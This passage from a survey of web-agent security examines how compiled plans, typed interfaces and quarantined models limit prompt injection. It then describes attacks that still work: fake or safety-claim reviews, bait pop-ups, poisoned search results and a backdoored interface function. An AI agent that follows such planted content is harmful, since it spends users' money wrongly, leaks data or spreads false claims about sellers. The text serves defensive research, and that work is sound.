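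Fixing the plan first works well if the request implies the steps. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark for such agents, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. A planner can tell from the request that the agent must read the file and then send money. A forged bill could change the amount or the recipient, but it couldn't make the agent reset a password.

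A web agent has no comparable list of tools, and many controls appear only after earlier clicks. A planner that can't read the page must therefore either predict what will be on it or be given functions with known effects to use instead of clicks.

### Planning for screens in advance

Foerster and colleagues use a planner that writes one long program with a branch for each situation it predicts. At each step, the program has a vision model describe the screen. A second model call checks whether the description meets a condition, such as a cookie banner being visible, and returns yes or no. The interpreter then follows the matching branch.

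These programs are much longer than CaMeL's. On AgentDojo, the average plan had 52 lines of code, 5 tool calls and 4 branches. For computer use, the average plan had 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches. About half of that plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance and improved a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures allow repeated attempts, but a user who wants one email sent can't let an agent try five times and keep the best result. The 57% comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. The protected agent solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on the first. The 19% is the increase from the 24.4% of tasks that the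 small model solved unprotected to the 29.0% it solved within three attempts with protection. On the first attempt, the protected model solved about 22%, slightly fewer than without protection.

Nikolić and colleagues object that such a planner can't read even the parts of the page that the site's owner wrote. The design also depends on a vision model to find the coordinates for each click. If an attacker's image causes that model to return the wrong coordinates, the program performs the planned click in the wrong place.

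### Replacing clicks with functions

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) argues for the other solution, which is to give each site a *typed interface*, a list of functions such as "search the catalogue" or "add to cart", with documented inputs, outputs and effects. The site could provide this interface, or the agent's developer could write functions that operate the site's pages through browser automation.

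The protection comes from fixing the sequence of calls before the reviews arrive, since the interface alone doesn't stop an attack. Suppose an ordinary agent calls a function that returns reviews, and one of them is Eve's. If the agent reads it before choosing its next function, it may follow her instruction and call "add to cart" even though Alice asked only for a summary. A correctly working interface would allow this because both calls are valid.

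Chow and colleagues built a working agent on this principle, called *Baya*. It handles a task as follows:

1. **Preparation.** Before any user makes a request, the researchers write the site's interface by hand. They start from the functions that the site already offers to other software and fill the gaps with browser automation. Each function has a contract that states its input and output types, what must be true before the call, what the call changes and which errors it can return.
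2. **Compilation.** A coding agent receives the user's request and searches the interface's documentation for suitable functions. It writes a Python program and tests it on invented responses. It has no access to the network, the live site or the user's credentials.
3. **Execution.** A separate process, which does have the credentials, runs the program on the site. If a step requires judgement about a piece of text, the program can call a model that has no tools and returns only a value.
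4. **Repair.** If the program fails, the coding agent receives the old program and a restricted error message, and writes a new version. It can do this up to three times.

Repairing the plan could expose the coding agent to a stranger's text. An error that says a filter field is invalid is harmless, but one that quotes a product's title would show the agent whatever the seller wrote there. Baya therefore requires error messages to contain no content from the site, and Chow and colleagues treat a function that breaks this rule as outside their threat model. However, one of their examples includes the body of the server's reply in the error message, so whoever builds the interface has to check that the server never quotes users' text in such replies.

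### Where Eve's review can have an effect

Suppose Alice asks for the best-reviewed bow tie under $30. A compiled program might look like this:

```
ties = search_products("bow tie")
ties = keep those in stock with price < 30
if ties is empty:
    report "none found" and stop

for each tie in ties:
    reviews = get_reviews(tie.sku)
    for each review in reviews:
        answer = ask_model("Does this buyer praise the tie?",
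                           review, type = yes/no)
    tie.score = share of answers that are "yes"

best = the tie with the highest score
add_to_cart(best.sku, quantity = 1)
place_order()
```

Eve's text enters the program through `get_reviews` and goes to a model that can answer only yes or no. As with masking, the most she can do is change that answer, which may change the tie's score and therefore which tie Alice gets. She can't get Alice's card number in a reply or reset Alice's password, because the program contains no call that does either. She also can't make the agent ignore the price limit, because the limit comes from Alice's request and ordinary code applies it.

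A simpler version would use the star ratings that `search_products` returns and never read the reviews. The text of Eve's review would then have no effect, although her star rating would still count. Piet and colleagues call a task *safe* if a program can do it without a model at run time. They call it *safe with influence* if the program needs a model to interpret text but its possible actions are fixed in advance. A task is *replan-needed* if the agent has to discover its instructions along the way.

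### What the tests measured

Chow and colleagues compared Baya with two agents that choose each action after reading the latest page or response. One could use only the browser, and the other could also use Baya's interface. The task results are averages across three models on 581 WebArena tasks from four sites. The attack results are averages across two of those models and a third, different one, on 84 WASP attacks from two sites.

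| Agent | Tasks completed | Attacks started | Attacks completed | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 0% | 327 s | $0.70 |
| Browser and interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | 0.9% | 87 s | $0.34 |
| Browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 0% | 60 s | $0.16 |

The gap between 0% and 25.5% makes the security result look stronger than it is. The browser-only agent began to follow the injected instruction in 25.5% of runs but never completed an attack. Baya's 0% is still expected from its design, since the coding agent never receives the planted text. But WASP's attacks were written for agents that read pages as they go, so they are a weak test of attack routes specific to Baya, such as its error messages.

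Baya's higher task success is more surprising, because security measures usually make an agent less capable. About half of its lead over the browser-only agent could come from the interface, since the agent with both tools also did better. Chow and colleagues attribute part of the rest to writing a whole program in advance. In one case, a step-by-step agent did not restrict a search to the right customer and reported somebody else's orders. Baya included the restriction and tested for it.

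Some of Baya's advantage in this comparison, however, may come from better coding software and more computation rather than from planning in advance. Baya's models ran inside coding software such as Claude Code and Codex, while the other agents called the models directly. Baya also used about twice as many tokens as the agent with both tools.

The advantage also varied by model. Baya beat the better of the other two agents by 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. On the two shopping sites, it lost to the agent with both tools in three of six comparisons. A person can repeat an old order with one click on "Reorder", but a program may have to find the customer and the item, create a cart, and supply shipping and payment details.

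Baya never did worse than either rival on GitLab. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) suggests the opposite pattern, since it recommends complete advance planning for uniform sites such as online shops and step-by-step planning for changeable ones such as GitLab. A typed interface may explain the difference, because it hides changes in GitLab's pages from the program.

Baya also did worse than the other two agents on some of the ordinary tasks in the attack test. When the agents used Claude on the forum, Baya completed 61.1% of these tasks, compared with 91.7% for the agent with both tools and 100% for the browser-only agent. None of the three completed an attack in that setting, so Baya's extra protection made it less useful without preventing any additional attacks.

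The researchers could compare Baya with Untrusted Content Masking only on GitLab, where masking rules already existed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 143 of 154 tasks and the masking agent completed 116. Neither began to follow any of the 48 GitLab attacks.

The agent takes five and a half minutes to do an errand that a person could do in one, and most of that time goes into writing and testing the program. An agent could save programs for common errands and reuse them. Chow and colleagues propose this but don't measure how much time it would save. A saved program would also let Alice, or a separate checking tool, inspect every possible action before the agent starts.

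### Building and maintaining the interface

Someone has to prepare each site before the agent can use it. Sites' existing interfaces for other software often cover only part of what the sites can do. WebArena's forum offers 16 functions, enough for 33% of the benchmark's forum tasks, but none for voting or posting a reply. GitLab offers more than a thousand, but some actions are possible only through its pages.

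An interface's documentation can also be wrong. A shop's interface may list a product's size and colour as optional even though the shop rejects clothing orders without them. The researchers had to find and document such rules, and they chose which missing functions to add based on what the benchmark's tasks needed. The 77.8% therefore comes from sites that experts had prepared for those tasks, and a less carefully prepared interface would probably support fewer of them.

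Writing Baya's interface takes work similar to writing sitemaps for ceLLMate, but omissions are less dangerous. If a function is missing from the interface, no program can call it, so a task that needs it fails safely. It would be more serious if a function did something its documentation doesn't mention.

An attacker could cause such a mistake if developers let a model build the interface automatically, because the model would have to explore the live site and might read Eve's review there. Piet and colleagues give the example of a function that is supposed to fetch reviews but also secretly sends data to an attacker. Every later program that used it would be compromised, even if the coding agent never read a stranger's text. Developers could reduce this risk by working from the site's source code or from test accounts without real users' posts, and by checking which requests each function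 makes. Piet and colleagues say that doing this across many changing sites is an unsolved problem.

Compiled programs also handle unexpected situations poorly. If Alice types "furnture", the program may search for that word, find nothing and stop. An agent that reads the empty result would probably correct the spelling. The coding agent can prepare for such cases by adding retries or asking Alice a question first, but it can't foresee all of them.

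### How many tasks can an agent plan in advance?

Piet and colleagues classified all 860 tasks in their version of WebArena. They rated 699 (81%) as safe, 161 (19%) as safe with influence and none as replan-needed. They conclude that the main obstacle is missing interfaces, and that these tasks don't require agents to decide as they go.

The classification rests on the judgement of six annotators, who asked whether a program could do each task if the site had a complete, trustworthy interface. They didn't run an agent. One person first labelled each site's tasks, and the group then settled disagreements. Baya completed most of the tasks its researchers kept, which supports the general conclusion. But the researchers had removed 42 tasks as ambiguous or impossible, along with all 31 that involved more than one site. Real users make vague requests and use several sites for one errand, and both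 make advance planning harder.

The share of tasks that need a model is also uncertain. On the four sites Baya used, the annotators expected 113 of 709 tasks (16%) to need one, but only 11 of Baya's 627 programs (1.8%) called a model. Ordinary code may do more than the annotators thought. Some programs may also have matched words where the task required understanding the text. For example, a search for "small" won't find every reviewer who complains that a pair of headphones doesn't fit.

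Benchmark design strongly affects how many tasks appear plannable. Li and colleagues count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring replanning. They argue that a defence can look good on such a benchmark simply by making the agent stick to its first plan. Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 longer tasks. Each requires replanning and includes helpful instructions from outside content, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. Agents using CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks there. AgentDyn gives its agents documented tools, so missing interfaces can't fully explain the failures.

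AgentDyn doesn't show what people usually ask for either, because its designers included only tasks that need replanning. WebArena has no such tasks by Piet and colleagues' count, and neither benchmark is a sample of real requests. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *AutoDojo* that people typically leave details for the agent to work out, but they cite no usage data. They distinguish requests that leave only the details open from those that leave the action open. "Pay this bill" leaves only the details open, and a program can handle it by reading the amount from the bill. The earlier request to do whatever the boss's email says leaves the action open, so a planner can't write a program for it in advance.

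In Ma and colleagues' tests of tool-using agents, attacks succeeded much more often when the request didn't specify the action. Planning in advance therefore can't cover the kind of request on which attacks worked best. If Alice makes such a request, the agent could stop and ask her to state the steps, so that the plan comes from a trusted source. Piet and colleagues would also let the agent go back to alternating between reading and acting, but only if she agrees, and with limits such as read-only access or her approval for every change.

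## What can a poster still do to an agent that cannot be redirected?

Although typed answers and fixed plans stop Eve from adding an action to Alice's errand, she can still lie about a bow tie, and the lie may change which tie the agent buys.

### A false "yes"

Suppose Eve sells ties on shopping.com, and Alice asks for the tie under $30 that reviewers recommend most. Two ties fit. An honest seller's tie has 20 reviews, 14 of them favourable. Eve's tie has one review, which she wrote from a second account. The agent works through its plan:

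1. It searches for ties under $30 and finds both.
2. For each review, it asks a quarantined model whether the buyer recommends the tie, and accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. It receives "yes" for 14 of the honest seller's 20 reviews, or 70%, and for Eve's only review, or 100%.
4. It buys the tie with the higher share.

Eve can influence the purchase without injecting an instruction, because the quarantined model correctly classifies her review as recommending the tie. The software can check that the model's answer is "yes" or "no", but not whether the recommendation is honest. The plan also has to let the answers affect the purchase, since Alice asked for that.

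A designer can reduce a single review's influence on the agent. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built a shopping agent whose quarantined model turns each review into two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. If 20 genuine reviews all score 8 for support, adding one fake review that scores 0 leaves the median at 8, and an attacker needs 21 such fakes to bring it down to 0.

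Jacob and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, now an old model, on 500 shopping requests. In 31.7% of cases, an instruction injected into one review stopped the undefended agent from choosing a product it would otherwise have chosen. This never happened with the defence. But they acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent misinformation or deception. If a product has only one review, for example, that review alone determines the median.

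Chow and colleagues leave this kind of attack outside the scope of their defences, and so do Villa and Tan, who expect the model's own reasoning to handle it better than limits on access can.

### How far reviews and listings change a choice

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured what influences a shopping agent when nobody is attacking it. They showed models a mock shop with eight products, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted a model in which each product j has a score Uⱼ, and the agent chooses it with probability

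P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

With Claude Sonnet 4, an extra 0.1 stars in a product's rating added about 0.49 to its score. This multiplies the product's odds of being selected by e^0.49, or about 1.63, which raises a 10% chance of selection to 15.4%. The same increase in rating raised a 10% chance to 20.3% with GPT-4.1 and 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models date from 2025.

The number of fake reviews needed for such a change depends on how many genuine ones there are. If n genuine reviews average 4.5 stars, an attacker needs n/4 fake five-star reviews to raise the average to 4.6. That means two for a product with eight reviews, but 50 for a product with 200.

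Sellers can also influence agents through honest descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Three quarters of the individual changes were not statistically significant, but the largest was 23.6 points.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested dishonest business descriptions, using tactics from stoking fear about competitors to injecting instructions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two smaller open models paid manipulative businesses more even when those businesses used only ordinary psychological tactics, and injected instructions often redirected all of these models' payments.

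*Voluntary Servitude* studies the attacker whose position is closest to Eve's. It planted reviews that claimed established travel providers had endangered customers and recommended an invented provider instead. None of the reviews addressed the model or gave it an instruction. The test covered ten kinds of service with 50 questions each, and a quarter of the reviews on each page were fake.

In the runs with full controls, on four models, safety claims led the model to recommend the invented provider 60.4% of the time, compared with 66.0% for injected instructions. Accusations of unethical conduct led to that recommendation only 8.2% of the time, about the same as plain praise for the invented provider (6.8%). The safety claims usually worked because the model ruled out the established providers as dangerous. Two commercial injection detectors passed 100% and 78% of the reviews with safety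 claims, since these contained no command to detect.

The attack may not have needed such a large share of fake reviews. In a smaller test on one kind of service, it succeeded 74% of the time with four fakes among 120 reviews, compared with 78% with 32 fakes.

The researchers also showed a poisoned page to four browser agents, with 20 trials for each attack. Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant recommended the invented provider every time, Comet did so in 60% of trials, and OpenAI's Codex browser did so in 20%. Injected instructions succeeded less often on every agent except Brave's, where they also worked every time. The agents only made recommendations, and the researchers hosted the page themselves, so the fake content didn't have to get past a platform's moderators.

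Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested product recommendations based on web searches. They saved ten search results for each of 225 products, replaced the main brand in some pages with an invented one, and gave the results to 12 models. With the top three pages altered, the models recommended the invented brand in 13.3 to 73.8% of cases. A single altered page succeeded in up to 27% of cases when it ranked first, but in only 1 to 4% when it ranked anywhere lower.

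A commenter can't replace a brand throughout somebody else's page. Luo and Chen also tried adding a promotional paragraph without changing the rest of the page, which is closer to posting a comment. This was the weakest of their three methods on average. The 73.8% therefore better indicates what the owner of several high-ranking pages could do than what Eve could do with a comment.

### Requests that resemble the task

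A page can also persuade an agent to take an extra step that looks like part of the job. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) call this *AgentBait* in *When Bots Take the Bait*. They built 500 tasks, such as shopping and filling in surveys, and added pop-ups or form fields that used familiar tricks. For example, a survey might promise a prize and then ask for a bank card number. The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of cases on average across five open-source agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o.

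A request's success depended on how well it fitted the task. Requests that conflicted with the user's goal succeeded 53 to 55% of the time, and those that seemed consistent with it but went too far succeeded 72 to 75% of the time. The rate rose to 81% when the requested action matched the goal and only the surrounding story contradicted what the agent knew. A least-privilege defence can block many requests in the first group, but it has fewer grounds to block those in the other two, which succeeded more often.

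In a smaller experiment with a similar result, the researchers added an extra step to the end of a course registration form. Agents carried it out in 55% of trials when the form gave no reason for it, in 78.4% when the form said the step would complete registration for the course the user wanted, and in 48.4% when the form named a different course.

These results apply more to site owners and advertisers than to commenters, because the attacker controlled pop-ups and form fields. Many of the attacker's goals, such as downloading malware, also go beyond outcome manipulation. Attacks succeeded somewhat less often on copies of 26 real sites, according to Wu and colleagues because the agents couldn't handle the more complex pages.

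Wu and colleagues' defence, *Supervisor*, checks whether the page agrees with facts the agent already has and whether each action stays within the user's goal. It reduced attack success by up to 78.1% on average. But if the page contradicts no known fact and the action matches the goal, they don't count the case as AgentBait. A believable fake review that leads the agent to buy one tie instead of another would probably fall outside their definition.

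### False summaries

A false comment can do harm even if the agent has no permission to buy anything. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a program that only summarises product reviews. It has no tools, but a reviewer can still inject an instruction to promote one product or discredit another.

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report. They simulated the attack by changing what three open research systems received from a search engine, without altering any live page. Their measure separates two steps:

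P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

When the search returned the altered text to the agent (exposure), as few as 13 words added to the excerpt of one search result got the attacker's product or business into 38 to 51% of reports. When the agent received a whole Reddit thread in which the false comment made up at most 4% of the text, the rate was still 30 to 53%.

A poster is less likely to influence the answer to an ordinary question because the agent may not read the poster's text. In a test with 460 questions about risky dietary supplements, altering one page led the agent to recommend an invented compound about 10% of the time.

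Masking and fixed plans don't solve this, because a summary has to depend on the text it summarises. Chow and colleagues exclude misinformation from Baya's guarantees. An agent could quote its sources and state how many people made each claim, which would help Alice notice that a warning came from a single reviewer.

### Failed tasks and attacks over several pages

A poster may want only to make the agent fail, and the *Mind the Web* payloads for this require no access to the user's accounts. Villa and Tan tested one version, a pop-up with a false message that the task was complete. It reduced an undefended agent's task success rate from 29.9% to 2.3%, and Prismata raised the rate under attack to 24.8%.

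Prismata can't remove every such message, because some tasks require the agent to read strangers' text. A fixed plan doesn't guarantee a result either. If Alice wants a tie that nobody has reported as causing a rash, Eve can post one false complaint about each tie. The program then correctly reports that no tie qualifies. Chow and colleagues exclude such denial-of-service attacks.

Attackers can also spread their claims over several pages. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that develop over many steps, includes a case with three persuasive messages in search results and four on product pages. The shopping agent was supposed to look for a low price, but it chose an item at $49.99 after seeing one at $13.71. Iqbal excludes attacks across several pages from INTACT's threat model. Prismata filters each new page, but the task still allows the agent to read some claims, and these can build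 on one another.

A poster can use an agent to harm someone other than its user. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes a task in which the user asks an agent to write a review based on recent comments. One comment contains an instruction to include false claims about contamination, and the attack succeeds if the agent posts them in a negative review. Posting a review is already part of the agent's task, but the false claims harm the seller. Other agents might then treat the review as independent support for the original lie.

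### A moderation problem or an agent problem

Villa and Tan's case for leaving fake reviews to moderators has some support. Platforms have dealt with fake reviews for years, and they can see which accounts post together and when. *Voluntary Servitude* cites work on Yelp data in which reviewers' behaviour was much more useful for identifying suspect reviews than the wording of the reviews. An agent that receives only the page can't check most of that behaviour. Moderators can also adapt. Zhang and colleagues report that several online communities changed their practices after attackers targeted them with text meant to influence AI answers.

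Moderation based on wording is likely to become less useful. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can distinguish fake product reviews written by language models from genuine ones. If four reviews are enough to influence an agent, an attacker may not need the large campaigns that platforms detect most easily.

The opposing view is that agents make the old problem worse because many of them act alike, act quickly and have no person checking what they read. The evidence that they act alike is fairly good. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one research system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Allouah and colleagues found that agents sometimes concentrated their purchases on a few products and never chose certain brands.

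Different models often made different choices, though. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash also changed which products it favoured. A fake review that works on one model may therefore have little effect on others, or stop working after an update.

Luo and Chen cite a March 2026 China Central Television investigation into companies that sell fake reviews aimed at AI assistants. By posting these reviews, the companies could get an invented brand into the assistants' top recommendations within hours. The investigation shows that people already pay for this kind of manipulation, but not how many shoppers it has misled.

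The effect of having no human reader is harder to judge. Allouah and colleagues deliberately left out a comparison with human shoppers, and the experiments on planted reviews compare models with one another. People also avoid products that reviewers call dangerous, so a 60.4% success rate against models doesn't show that people would do better. But agents may make a false claim harder for the user to notice. In Luo and Chen's tests, answers that recommended the invented brand often cited community discussion that appeared nowhere in the altered pages.

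Agent developers can reduce the problem without waiting for moderators. *Voluntary Servitude* tests an added instruction that requires the agent to find independent support before rejecting a provider on safety grounds. Across 450 answers from three models, this reduced the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. The agents still mentioned the alleged danger in nearly every answer, but rarely rejected a provider because of it.

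Such instructions need testing, because the wrong one can backfire. When Luo and Chen told models to be sceptical, commercial closed models recommended the invented brand 24 percentage points more often on average. The corroboration rule has not been tested against an attacker who knows about it and posts the same false warning from several accounts in different words. Even when nobody is attacking, the rule can lead an agent to discount a true warning, because the first customer to report a real danger has no independent support.
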